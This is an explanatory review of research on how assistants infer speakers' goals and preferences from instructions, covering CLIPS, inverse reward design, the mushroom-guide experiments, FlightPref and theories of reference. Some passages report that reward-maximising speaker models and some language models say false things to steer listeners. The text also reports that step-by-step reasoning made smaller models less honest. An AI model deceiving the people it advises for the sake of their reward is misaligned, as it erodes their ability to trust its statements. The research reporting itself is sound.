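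The speaker was a program that followed a prepared plan for as long as it could, and switched to a nearly optimal joint plan if the assistant's actions made the original one impossible. It stopped cooperating and planned alone once the assistant's behaviour was ten times more likely to have come from random choices than from a plan for the true goal. In the main test, the assistant stopped updating its probabilities once the speaker had given the instructions, so that it had the same information as the people in the comparison group.

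Those people were 100 participants in the United States. Each judged 15 gem puzzles, and each puzzle received 50 answers. They watched an animation of the speaker's movements and read the instruction, then ticked every gem they thought the speaker might want and the keys or doors the robot should help with. They earned a bonus for accuracy, and the bonus for including the right gem was smaller if they ticked more gems.

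The researchers ran CLIPS with only the speaker's words and with only the speaker's movements to find out which parts of it mattered. They also built two literal listeners, which used a language model to work out the command but ignored the speaker's goal. If the speaker asked for a red key and there were several, the "naive" listener chose one at random and the "efficient" one chose whichever took the least effort. Finally, they tested GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, by giving it the rules, the instruction and a picture of the final position.

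The table gives the results for the gem puzzles. Precision is the share of the assistant's chosen keys and doors that were right, and recall is the share of the right ones that it chose. Plan lengths are relative to CLIPS.

| Method | Probability of true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length | Correlation with people (goal) | Correlation with people (help) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
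| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – | – | – |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Movements only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Literal, efficient | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 | – | 0.47 |
| Literal, naive | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.54 | – | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – | 0.10 | 0.11 |

With four gems, a blind guess would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so the movements alone helped little. They were useful when combined with the words, because they helped to show which red key or which door the speaker meant. A perfect score of 1 wasn't possible, since some puzzles leave two or three gems equally plausible to any observer. The researchers designed the puzzles to vary how much the words and movements revealed about the goal, so the gap between 0.55 and 0.74 may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

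In the gem puzzles, the literal listeners carried out the command and then stopped, leaving the speaker to finish alone. The extra 55% in the length of their plans therefore reflects both choosing the wrong key and doing nothing afterwards. However, the researchers made the literal listeners' job easier by removing the speaker's own part from requests such as "I'm getting the red key, can you get the blue key?"

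CLIPS gave the true goal a higher probability than the participants did, but part of the difference may come from the answer format, since people could tick a gem but couldn't rate it twice as likely as another. Correlations with the participants' average answers are more informative. The typical participant's answers had correlations of 0.85 for the goal and 0.87 for how to help. CLIPS's answers had correlations of 0.93 and 0.96, so it predicted the group's average judgment better than most participants did.

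In VirtualHome, where nobody collected human judgments, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from movements alone. It had perfect recall and a precision of 0.87, so it brought everything the speaker needed and sometimes a few extra items.

Instructions matter less if the assistant can keep watching the speaker. In the gem puzzles, the movements-only version's plans went from 68% longer than those of CLIPS to 15% longer when the assistant kept updating its guess about the goal while it helped. In VirtualHome, they were 3% longer. CLIPS gained little from continued watching because it usually had the information it needed from the start. In one VirtualHome task, continued watching did harm because the assistant and the simulated speaker ended up in a livelock, in which both keep reacting to each other without making progress.

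### What the words add, and when

The 2023 study by Ying and colleagues shows more directly how the value of an instruction changes over time. Each of the 120 participants watched ten of 20 animations in which a human and a robot worked together on a gem puzzle. At four or five points in each animation, they ticked the gems that the team might be after. Half saw the human's instruction at the beginning, and the other half saw only the movements.

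In one of them, the human can walk straight to the green gem but needs the robot's help to reach any of the others, and asks, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" Participants who saw this request favoured the yellow and blue gems from the start, as these are nearest to the blue door. They had reason to doubt the green gem, which required no help, and the red one, which is closer to a red door. Participants who saw only the movements initially rated all four gems as nearly equally likely, and some still thought the green gem was possible after the robot had picked up the blue key.

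Across all the animations, the average probability of the true goal developed as follows:

| | Before any movement | Midpoint | Last judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People, without instruction | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, with instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model, without instruction | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

By the end, the instruction made almost no difference. An onlooker can wait until the goal is obvious, but an assistant that does so misses most of its chances to help.

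The model's correlation of 0.965 with people who saw the instruction is less impressive given that a version that ignored the instruction still reached 0.87 with the same people. Many of the judgments came late in the animation, when the movements had already made the answer clear. The researchers also chose the model's level of randomness to fit these participants, although other moderate levels gave similar results. The 2024 test is harder in its timing, because it uses a single judgment made when the assistant has to start helping.

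Ying and colleagues also noticed that the model could make mistakes when the human stood still for a few extra turns, though they did not measure this. The single failure of CLIPS in the gem puzzles had a similar cause. Both models treat inefficient behaviour as evidence about the goal, though it might instead reflect something about the person.

### Two keys when the speaker asked for one

In another gem puzzle, the speaker asks for a red key. Two red doors stand between the speaker and the red gem, and each key works only once, so the speaker needs two. The literal listeners fetch only one key, but CLIPS fetches both, as most participants thought the robot should.

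CLIPS can do this because it allows for speakers who leave out some of the steps they need. Once the assistant has inferred that the speaker wants the red gem, it looks for the most efficient way to get the speaker there, which includes the second key. The instruction affects only what the assistant believes about the goal, because the rule for choosing an action contains no reward for doing as the speaker asked.

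This is the closest CLIPS comes in these tests to repairing a faulty request. The speaker does need a red key, and the request's only fault is that it leaves out a step. The assistant has to add that step to the speaker's plan, but never has to replace one that won't work.

### Do newer language models need the planner?

Much of the trouble with GPT-4V, a 2023 model, was in its visual perception. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, it made up labels for objects and misidentified which gems were behind which doors. Its reasoning was coherent in itself and correctly treated keys as a way to open doors and reach gems. They predicted that such models might do much better if given the map in symbolic form.

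Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) ran a similar test in *Theory of Mind in Action*. They adapted 16 mazes from the CLIPS study, wrote them out as text, and paired them with 20 instructions, of which eight were clear, six incomplete and six ambiguous. A language model played the assistant and had to identify the gem and plan how to help, as did 52 students with backgrounds in science and engineering. With seven worked examples of the reasoning in its prompt, GPT-4o identified the right gem in 85% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 80%, compared with 80.38% for the students. The smaller Gemma-3-27B was right in only 30%.

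However, the students hadn't seen those seven examples, only the rules and two explained puzzles. With nearly the same material, GPT-4o scored 50% and DeepSeek-R1 60%. There were only 20 problems, so one more correct answer adds five percentage points, and small differences mean little. These scores can't be compared directly with the 0.74 for CLIPS, because Saad and colleagues marked a single answer right or wrong, while the CLIPS figure is the probability given to the true gem.

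The test also includes an incomplete request. The speaker asks, "Give me a red key for this door?" but needs two red keys to reach the gem. With or without the worked examples, DeepSeek-R1 fetched only the nearest one, and its output wrongly described the other as blocked by walls. A planner with the correct map wouldn't make this mistake.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) compared several models' goal judgments with people's in 30 two-player gem mazes. The correlation was 0.36 for GPT-4o and 0.81 for o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model, it was only 0.11. When Gemini just translated the rules and pictures into a formal description and an inverse planning program inferred the goals, the correlation rose to 0.78. The paper describes no spoken requests in these mazes,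 so the result applies to inferring goals from movements, not to understanding instructions.

The same study changed the rules in some single-player mazes. When one key could open every door of its colour, o3's correlation with people was 0.52, compared with 0.75 for the combined system. This suggests that the planner's main advantage over a strong model is steadier performance in unfamiliar situations. In *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (2025), Zhi-Xuan described CLIPS as much more reliable than language models alone. That was true of GPT-4V, but o3's results make the general claim doubtful, and developers have since released much stronger models.

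Some newer systems keep the logic of inverse planning but implement it differently. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) has a language model predict what the person would do under each possible goal, then compare these predictions with what the person did, which avoids computing a full plan for every goal. *MindZero* (2026) instead uses a planner during training to estimate how likely each action would be for someone with a given goal, so that the trained model can infer goals quickly while it helps.

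### Speakers who had the facts right

None of the tests of CLIPS involved a speaker with a false belief about the world. In the gem puzzles, where both players see the whole map, the instructions were ambiguous or incomplete, but the speaker never asked for a useless key or a door that led nowhere. The scoring also could not have rewarded an assistant for rightly departing from a request, because help counted as correct only if it was consistent with the instruction.

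The simulated speaker made the tests even easier because it planned from the true map and expected the assistant to follow a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes speakers do. The researchers based the instructions on what people had said in exploratory studies, but no person asked for or received help in the tests themselves. The close agreement with human judgments shows that CLIPS interprets a well-informed speaker's instructions much as onlookers do. The experiment did not test how people interpret instructions from a misinformed speaker, which they might do quite differently.

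Saad and colleagues considered including such speakers but decided against it. Their scheme has a category for "invalid" instructions, which contain false information about what is possible. They left it out because they thought it was less typical of cooperation and more a matter of detecting deception or sarcasm, or dealing with a conversation that has broken down. However, someone who misremembers where the tea is and asks for the left cupboard is still trying to cooperate.

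## How does treating language as reward design reveal what a speaker wants?

CLIPS infers the goal of the current task, and the assistant has no further use for that goal once the task is done. But what people ask for also reveals preferences that outlast a single task. Someone who asks for "the JetBlue flight" may well want the same airline next time, and an assistant that infers this could book the next trip unprompted. Related methods try to learn such preferences as a reward function. They treat speaking as a design problem, in which the speaker looks for words that will get the listener to behave well.

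### The penalty that Alice forgot

The approach grew out of a problem in robot engineering. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt paths, so she writes and tests her reward function only for these. The robot then comes to some lava, which the function doesn't penalize. A robot that takes the function literally may drive through it.

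Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat Alice's function as evidence about what she wants. They call the function she wrote the proxy, and assume that she chose it because it produces good behaviour in the setting she had in mind:

P(proxy | true reward, training world) ∝ exp(β · V)

V is the average true reward the robot would collect by following the proxy in the training world. The formula is Boltzmann rationality again, except that Alice chooses a whole reward function. Inverse reward design uses Bayes' rule to invert the formula and compute the probability of each possible true reward function, given the proxy and the setting Alice wrote it for.

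The training world contains no lava, so Alice had equal reason to write this proxy whether she wants to avoid lava or doesn't mind it. The robot becomes fairly sure how she weighs grass against distance, but remains as unsure as before about how she feels about lava.

The exact calculation is computationally demanding because the robot has to compare Alice's proxy with every other proxy she could have written, and each comparison means solving a planning problem. One of the paper's approximations can be interpreted as the robot working out how it would behave in the training world under her proxy, then inferring her reward function as if she had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The more the robot trusts her skill as a designer, the larger β is.

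To act on what it has inferred, the robot samples candidate reward functions and chooses the route with the highest worst-case reward. Maximising expected reward would ignore its uncertainty, because that gives the same plan as following the candidates' mean, in which high and low values for lava can cancel out. In simulated grids where 5% of the squares were lava, this robot drove into lava much less often than one that took its reward function literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. The results were weaker when software first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target, because some of the lava then looked like a target.

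This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will often need to ask Alice questions. Their model treats her errors as random, and they leave systematic errors to later work.

### A guide, a tourist and nine kinds of mushroom

In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues replace Alice's function with a sentence. They use a small game in which a guide knows what every mushroom is worth and a tourist doesn't. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, the paper with the cookies example, Sumers and colleagues have people play the same game.

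Each mushroom has a colour and a texture, and its value is the sum of the two. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth +1, solid 0 and striped −1. A spotted green mushroom is therefore worth 3, and a striped blue one −3. Each patch holds three different kinds of mushroom out of the nine, so there are 84 possible patches. The tourist picks one mushroom from each patch. No pick affects the next, so the tourist only needs to learn the values, not plan ahead. Researchers call this a contextual bandit problem.

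The guide can say only one thing, either an instruction or a description. An instruction names a mushroom, such as "take the spotted red one". A literal tourist takes that mushroom if the patch has one, and otherwise picks at random. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "spotted is worth +1". A literal tourist believes it, assumes nothing about the other features, and chooses among the mushrooms using the Boltzmann formula.

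The guide sees the first patch but not the ones that the tourist will visit later. The value of saying something therefore has two parts:

Present utility = Σ P(tourist picks mushroom | words, first patch) × value of mushroom

Future utility = the same quantity, averaged over all the patches the tourist might come to

Utility = (1/H) × present utility + (1 − 1/H) × future utility

H is the speaker's horizon, the number of patches in which the tourist will act on the advice. At H = 1, the guide considers only the current patch, as if supervising a single pick. As H grows, the guide increasingly prepares the tourist to forage alone.

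The next table shows this calculation for a literal tourist with β = 3 and a patch containing a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a solid blue one (−2).

| What the guide says | First patch only (H = 1) | Average future patch | H = 3 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| "Spotted is +1" (true) | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
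| "Spotted is +2" (false) | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.33 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 1.12 |

For a single patch, the instruction is the best thing to say. It does badly in later patches, because most have no spotted red mushroom and the tourist has to guess. At H = 3, the warning about blue is better, since it rules out the worst mushroom here and many bad ones elsewhere. At H = 10, the guide should talk about green, although this patch has no green mushroom.

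Sumers and colleagues simulated a nearly optimal guide in all 84 starting patches and found the same pattern. At H = 1, a guide who could only give instructions got the tourist the highest possible average, 1.75 per patch. Guides who could give both instructions and descriptions gave only descriptions when H was above 2. Instructions become more useful as patches get bigger, because an instruction can always single out the best mushroom, while a description of one feature often can't.

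### Guessing how far ahead the speaker was thinking

A pragmatic tourist runs this model of the guide backwards:

P(values | words, patch, H) ∝ P(words | values, patch, H) × P(values)

Treating language as reward design lets a listener apply inverse reward design, with the speaker's sentence as the proxy reward. This helps most with instructions, because a tourist who takes them literally can use them only when the named mushroom turns up again. If the guide says, "Take the spotted red one," a pragmatic tourist can infer that spotted red is probably better than solid red and solid blue, and therefore that spots are probably better than no spots and red better than blue. Both conclusions still help in patches with no spotted red mushroom.

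How much the tourist should conclude depends on the guide's horizon, H. A guide thinking only of this patch recommends spotted red because the alternatives are worse, but a guide thinking of ten patches would recommend it only if it were among the best mushrooms anywhere, which it isn't. In simulations by Sumers and colleagues, a pragmatic tourist who assumed a longer horizon than the guide's actual horizon of 1 generalised too far and earned less reward than a literal tourist. Milli and Dragan's warning about mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching therefore also applies to speech.

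Sumers and colleagues' remedy is to treat the horizon as another unknown. The tourist starts with equal probabilities for six horizons between 1 and 10, computes the inference under each, and adds up the results:

P(values | words, patch) ∝ Σ P(words | values, patch, H) × P(H) × P(values)

The tourist can now also learn from the form of the sentence. Short-horizon guides prefer instructions and long-horizon guides prefer descriptions, so the tourist generalises more cautiously from an instruction than from a description. In the simulations, this tourist gained less than one who knew the true horizon, but avoided the losses that came from assuming the wrong horizon.

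### Ninety-nine mushroom guides

For the experiment in *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online to play the guide and kept the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each advised 28 tourists. The screen showed the tourist's first patch and how many unknown patches would follow (none, one or three, for H = 1, 2 and 4). Participants chose one of nine instructions or 16 descriptions from menus and never found out what the tourists did with the advice.

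Of their 2,772 choices, 1,203 were instructions and 1,569 were descriptions. As the model predicts, people mostly gave instructions when the tourist was visiting a single patch and descriptions when there were more to come. The researchers then passed every choice to several simulated tourists and measured the average reward in future patches. They also measured regret, the total reward a tourist misses over 25 picks while learning from both experience and the advice.

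| Tourist | Reward per future patch | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Random picking earns 0 on average and perfect knowledge earns 1.75. After hearing one sentence, the best of these tourists earned a little over half of that maximum. On future reward, the tourist who inferred the horizon slightly outperformed the one who knew it. Real guides didn't follow the theory exactly, and a tourist who is less sure of the horizon loses less reward when the theory is wrong. Assuming H = 4 did little harm here, unlike in the simulations, probably because about two thirds of the tourists were going on to other patches.

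In 57% of cases, the guide instructed the tourist to take a kind of mushroom that wasn't the best, usually because the first patch didn't have the best kind. The literal tourist kept taking the named kind wherever it appeared, even after experience had shown that another was probably better.

Nearly all the benefit of pragmatic reasoning came from instructions, where it added 0.42 per patch. With descriptions, it made the tourist slightly worse off, by 0.07, because guides in the model say false things when that helps, and the participants almost never did.

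### Why a helpful speaker might exaggerate

The table for the single patch shows where this expectation comes from. If the guide truthfully says that spots are worth +1, the literal tourist picks the spotted red mushroom about 91% of the time. If the guide says +2, this rises above 99%. A guide who cares only about the tourist's reward will exaggerate, because the false belief about spots leads the tourist to make a better choice.

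Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, compared three simulated speakers in an equivalent game with coloured shapes. The first chose what to say to make the listener's beliefs accurate, the second to get the listener to choose the best available option, and the third to maximise the listener's expected reward, taking every option into account.

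| The speaker aims for | True statements | Listener picks the best option | Reward in this situation | Average reward in any situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 100% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| One chosen action | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Highest reward | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The two speakers who cared about actions said something false about two thirds of the time. Their advice more than doubled the listener's reward in the situation at hand but slightly lowered it in general, because the listener carried the distorted beliefs into other choices. When these speakers had to consider all nine options at once, they told the truth more often (44% and 53% of the time) and their advice worked better elsewhere. A perfectly rational reward-maximising speaker in that position told the truth every time. It did so without valuing honesty, because the truth about the most important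 feature is the most useful thing to tell a listener who has many different choices ahead.

The speaker in these models knows the true values and deliberately chooses a false sentence for its effect. A guide who mistakenly believed that spots were worth +2 would use the same words, but the models cannot represent that guide.

People seem to care about honesty for its own sake as well. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, proposed a speaker who values both truth and usefulness, and tested the idea in two experiments. Participants took both into account, and when the two conflicted they made a graded trade-off instead of always putting one first. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, the documentation of a code library that reimplements the model, gives the formula as:

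Utility = λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × truthfulness − cost

Relevance is the reward the listener can expect after hearing the words. Truthfulness is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. According to Linglib, a weight on relevance (λ) of 0.55 best fitted people's free choices. The best fit was 0.35 for participants nudged towards truthfulness and 0.85 for those nudged towards relevance.

These weights help to explain why the mushroom guides were so truthful. In the patch above, claiming +2 for spots instead of +1 raises the expected reward by 0.17. At λ = 0.55, the speaker gains about 0.09 from that increase but loses 0.90 by saying something false. Even at λ = 0.85 the exaggeration isn't worthwhile, although a false statement that prevented a very bad choice might be. The attention checks in the 2022 experiment may also have contributed by removing some of the people most willing to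 exaggerate. They asked people to pick the true value of a feature, and the researchers dropped anyone who did so in fewer than seven of eight cases.

An assistant may also take instructions from another AI system, which can balance honesty and helpfulness differently. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024) had language models play the speaker in the same kind of game. Training on human feedback made them both more honest and more helpful. Reasoning step by step before answering made them give more weight to helpfulness, and often made smaller models less honest. Those models are now old, but the finding suggests that an assistant shouldn't assume the same λ for every speaker.

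### What "the JetBlue flight" gives away

Mushroom guides must either instruct or describe, but ordinary sentences often do both. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) study requests such as "I'd like the JetBlue flight". Suppose that flight is also the most expensive. The customer called it "the JetBlue flight" rather than "the expensive flight", which suggests that they chose it for the airline and may still prefer to pay less. An assistant that looked only at the chosen flight might instead conclude that the customer likes expensive JetBlue flights.

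Earlier methods first worked out which action the words referred to and then inferred preferences from the action alone, so they lost this clue. Lin and colleagues' speaker has two reasons for choosing words:

P(words | preferences, flights) = α × P_action(words | preferences, flights) + (1 − α) × P_reward(words | preferences)

P_action is the probability that someone with given preferences would say the words to get the best flight on the current list. To compute it, the program finds the flight that person would want and calculates how well the words would lead a listener to it. P_reward is the probability that someone with those preferences would say the words regardless of which flights were on offer. α measures how nearsighted the speaker is, as the horizon does in the mushroom game, and the researchers set it to 0.5. After every request, the assistant uses Bayes' rule to infer the speaker's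 preferences from the words and carries the result into the next round.

To test the model, the researchers built a game called FlightPref. One online worker played a customer with made-up preferences over eight features of a flight, such as airline, price and number of stops, and another played the assistant. In each round, both players saw three flights. After the customer's first request, the assistant could book a flight unaided or ask for another description. A correct booking earned 25 points, a question lost 20 and a wrong booking lost 100, so customers had good reason to say things that would still be useful in later rounds. The researchers collected 2,568 utterances from 813 games. Some customers just named a price, while others listed everything they liked and disliked. Many requests fell between these, such as "one stop that is short".

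The score is how often the assistant picks the right flight from three it has never seen, using the preferences it inferred. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Method | Right flight chosen |
|---|---|
| Actions only (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Descriptions only (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Three of the eight preferences known exactly, nothing known about the rest | 60.2% |

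Combining the two sources improves accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points over descriptions alone. Modelling the speaker matters more. Accuracy fell by five to six points when Lin and colleagues predicted preferences directly from the words, without considering what else the customer could have said.

In the first rounds, the assistant learns most from explicit descriptions, because people start with the features they feel most strongly about. They then tend to repeat those features, so the choice of flight becomes more useful, since each new choice reveals something about all eight. An ideal assistant that knew in each round whether to rely on the action or the description would have reached 62.9%, so it would help to work out how nearsighted each request is, as the mushroom tourist does with the horizon.

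These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers evaluated it on the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had communicated best. The model also assumes that customers always refer to the flight they would like most, so it can't account for a customer who misread the list.

### Rewards from free-form language since 2025

Language models can skip the inference and translate words directly into a reward function. *A Signal Contract for Online Language Grounding and Discovery in Decision-Making* (2025) describes systems such as Text2Reward and Eureka, in which a language model turns a task description into reward code, mostly before the robot or program starts training. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) prompts a language model to act as a reward engineer and add a second reward function for how the user would like the task done.

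A system that compiles a description into code treats the words as the specification, so it has Alice's problem with the lava. If the user forgets to mention something, the reward function will leave it out too, unless the language model fills the gap from general knowledge. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a less direct method called EARS. A language model reads the description and judges which of two outcomes matches it better, and the program fits a reward function to many such judgments. The result was closer to the true reward than directly written code in nearly all settings, but EARS needed many more calls to the language model, and it did worse in one traffic simulation with a realistic description. The researchers wrote the descriptions from the true reward function, so the imaginary user was always right about what they wanted.

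Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) come closer to inverse reward design in *Masked IRL*, because they ask why the user said what they said. A robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. The user demonstrates a path and says, "Stay away," without saying from what. A language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and looks for an instruction that would explain the detour, such as "Stay away from the laptop". If several fit, it returns all of them.

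The language model then lists which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for that instruction. During training, the program adds random noise to the others and penalises the reward function if its output changes. This stops the robot from learning, for example, that the user likes curved paths. The method outperformed earlier language-based ones by as much as 15%, with up to 4.7 times less data. Hwang and colleagues treat the user as noisily rational in the usual way. They assume that an ambiguous instruction leaves something out, never that it names the wrong object.

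*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applies the Boltzmann speaker model to chatbots. It models a user's next message as a noisily rational choice under a hidden reward function, so ordinary replies are evidence of how good the last answer was. The paper presents this as a highly idealised way to understand its training method, not as a tested account of how people write.

Some researchers doubt that language should be turned into a reward function. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues that reducing a comment to one number loses information and is often arbitrary. A remark that an answer is correct but too long has no obvious score. The paper instead trains a model to produce the kind of answer that would draw a given comment, then prompts it with a favourable comment. This avoids losing information when the feedback is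 about the same kind of answer the model has to produce. But an assistant that has to weigh price against stops on a flight nobody has mentioned still needs some way to compare them, and a reward function is the most direct one.

### Lasting preferences and present goals

CLIPS and the reward-design methods both infer what would lead a sensible speaker to say these words. CLIPS infers a present goal, while reward design infers weights that should hold in situations neither party has seen yet, which makes a wrong inference more harmful. If the assistant mistakes the goal, it spoils one task, but if it wrongly concludes that a customer likes expensive flights, it may keep booking them until something corrects it.

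Reward design explains people's choice of words more fully than CLIPS does, because the speaker it models considers what the listener will do with the words, while the speaker in CLIPS mentions a random part of the plan. But the mushroom and flight tasks require only a single choice, so neither the mushroom model nor FlightPref could work out that a speaker needs two red keys to get through two red doors.

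The speakers also know different things. In CLIPS, the speaker knows the whole map. The customer in FlightPref sees the same flights as the assistant and is unlikely to be wrong about their own preferences. The mushroom guide doesn't know which patches come later, but does know the true value of every feature. These values are partly facts about mushrooms, and a real guide could have them wrong. If the guide believed that a poisonous kind was delicious, a pragmatic tourist would infer that mistaken value along with the correct ones and apply it in every patch.

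Alice is the exception, because she wrote her reward function without knowing about the lava. Inverse reward design accounts for this by evaluating the function in the world she had in mind, which is possible because the robot knows exactly what that world was. An assistant in a kitchen doesn't know which cupboard the speaker thinks the tea is in, so it would have to infer that as well.

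## What kinds of mistake can an instruction contain?

An instruction can rest on different kinds of mistake, such as being wrong about which cupboard holds the tea, and different mistakes call for different help. The table lists five kinds, with examples from the kitchen and the gem puzzle. In each example, the assistant knows the facts.

| Mistake | Example | What would serve the speaker |
|---|---|---|
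| Wrong description of the intended object | The speaker looks at the only key on the table and says, "Pass me the blue key." The key is purple. | Pass the purple key. |
| Wrong belief about where something is | The speaker wants tea and says, "Open the left cupboard." The tea is in the right one. | Open the right cupboard and mention that the tea is there. |
| Wrong belief about what an action will do | At a blue door, the speaker asks for the red key, thinking that any key opens any door. | Bring a blue key and explain that keys open only doors of their own colour. |
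| A plan that cannot reach the goal | The way to a gem leads through two red doors, but there is only one red key and it works only once. The speaker has overlooked the second door and says, "Unlock the red door." | Point out the second door before using up the key, and suggest another route if there is one. |
| Slip of the tongue | The speaker knows that the tea is in the right cupboard and points to it, but says, "Open the left cupboard." | Open the right cupboard. |

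Two of these speakers say exactly the same words. The one who misspoke already knows where the tea is, but the one who has mixed up the cupboards needs to be told, or they will make the same mistake tomorrow.

The kinds also overlap, since anyone who is wrong about what an action will do has a plan that won't work. The fourth row is for plans in which every step would do what the speaker expects, but the steps together wouldn't achieve the goal.

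An instruction can also cause problems when the speaker's beliefs are correct. A speaker who asks for "the red key" when there are three may know which one they need (ambiguity). A speaker who needs two red keys may mention only one (omission). The assistant may hear "key" when the speaker said "tea" (mishearing). A mushroom guide who exaggerates the value of spots is deliberately saying something false.

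An omission can be hard to tell from a faulty plan, because a speaker who thinks one red key is enough makes the same request as one who knows they need two but mentions only one. The assistant should bring two keys in both cases, but the speaker who thought one was enough will wonder what the second is for.

Ambiguity can also lead to further mistakes if nobody notices it. Goodman (1986), in *Reference and Reference Failures*, analysed recordings of people explaining to others how to assemble a toy water pump. In one phone call, an ambiguous description led the listener to push a valve into the wrong opening, where it fitted loosely. The speaker happened to say that it didn't have to fit right, so the listener didn't notice the mistake and attached the next part in the wrong place too.

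### The man with the martini glass

*Reference and Definite Descriptions* (Donnellan, 1966) gives the standard example of a wrong description. A guest at a party sees a man with a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The glass contains water, but the guest has still asked about a particular person, and anyone who knows that person can answer. In a second case, the chairman of the local Teetotalers Union hears that a man is drinking a martini at the union's annual party, and asks the same question with nobody particular in mind. If the report is false, his question has no straightforward answer.

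Donnellan calls the guest's use of the description referential and the chairman's attributive. The guest uses the description to draw attention to someone, and a name or another description would do as well. The chairman is asking about whoever fits the description, so if nobody does, he has asked about no one.

The same goes for instructions. If someone says, "Bring me the book on the table," and has a particular book in mind, the listener can bring one lying beside the table and ask whether it is the right one. But if the speaker has heard that somebody left a book on a prized antique table, where nothing should be, only a book on that table will do. Donnellan thinks the two uses differ in the speaker's intentions, not in the grammar or meaning of the words. An assistant therefore has to infer which use the speaker intends before it can disregard an error in the description.

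Donnellan also separates these errors from slips of the tongue. Someone who calls Congress the "United States Chamber of Deputies" because they have the title wrong did not mean to say "Congress", and might reject the correction. This suggests that repeating an instruction back to the speaker will catch many slips but few misdescriptions, because a speaker who believes the description will confirm it.

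In *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977), a response to Donnellan, Saul Kripke distinguishes what a speaker is referring to from what the speaker's words refer to, given their meaning. Often the speaker wants to talk about whatever fits the description. At other times, the speaker has a particular object in mind and believes that it fits. If that belief is false, the words don't refer to that object. Suppose another man at the party is drinking a martini from a tumbler. The guest is asking about the man with the water, but the words refer to the man with the tumbler.

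A mistaken instruction is more dangerous for an assistant when it describes an object that exists than when nothing fits the description, because in the second case the assistant at least knows that something is wrong. If someone says "Pass me the blue key" but needs a different key, and there is a blue key in the next room, a literal listener will fetch it and see no sign of a problem.

Donnellan had already distinguished what a speaker refers to from what a description denotes, so he and Kripke agree that these can be different objects. They disagree about whether this shows that descriptions themselves have two uses, or only that people can mean something other than what their words mean. An assistant doesn't need to settle this, because on either view it has to fetch the object the speaker meant.

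The assistant can't observe what the speaker has in mind, though. Smit's *Speaker's Reference, Semantic Reference and Public Reference* adds a third notion, the object that public cues indicate the speaker means. These cues might include where the speaker is looking and what they were just doing. They can also mislead, so the speaker may mean one key while the words fit a second and the cues suggest a third.

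### When the description matters to the request

An assistant may identify the intended object and still be wrong to hand it over. Kronfeld (1986), in *Donnellan's Distinction and a Computational Model of Reference*, calls a description functionally relevant if it helps the listener work out what the speaker is talking about, and conversationally relevant if it also bears on what the speaker is saying. In "The winner of this race will get $10,000", winning is the reason for the prize, so using another description of the same runner would change what the speaker is saying.

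Context can make up for an error in a description that only identifies an object. But if the description is conversationally relevant, meaning that it matters to the purpose of the request, the error makes the whole request fail. If a speaker says, "Pass me the clean mug," while looking at a dirty one, the assistant can tell which mug they mean. But it should bring a clean one instead, because the speaker presumably wants to drink from it.

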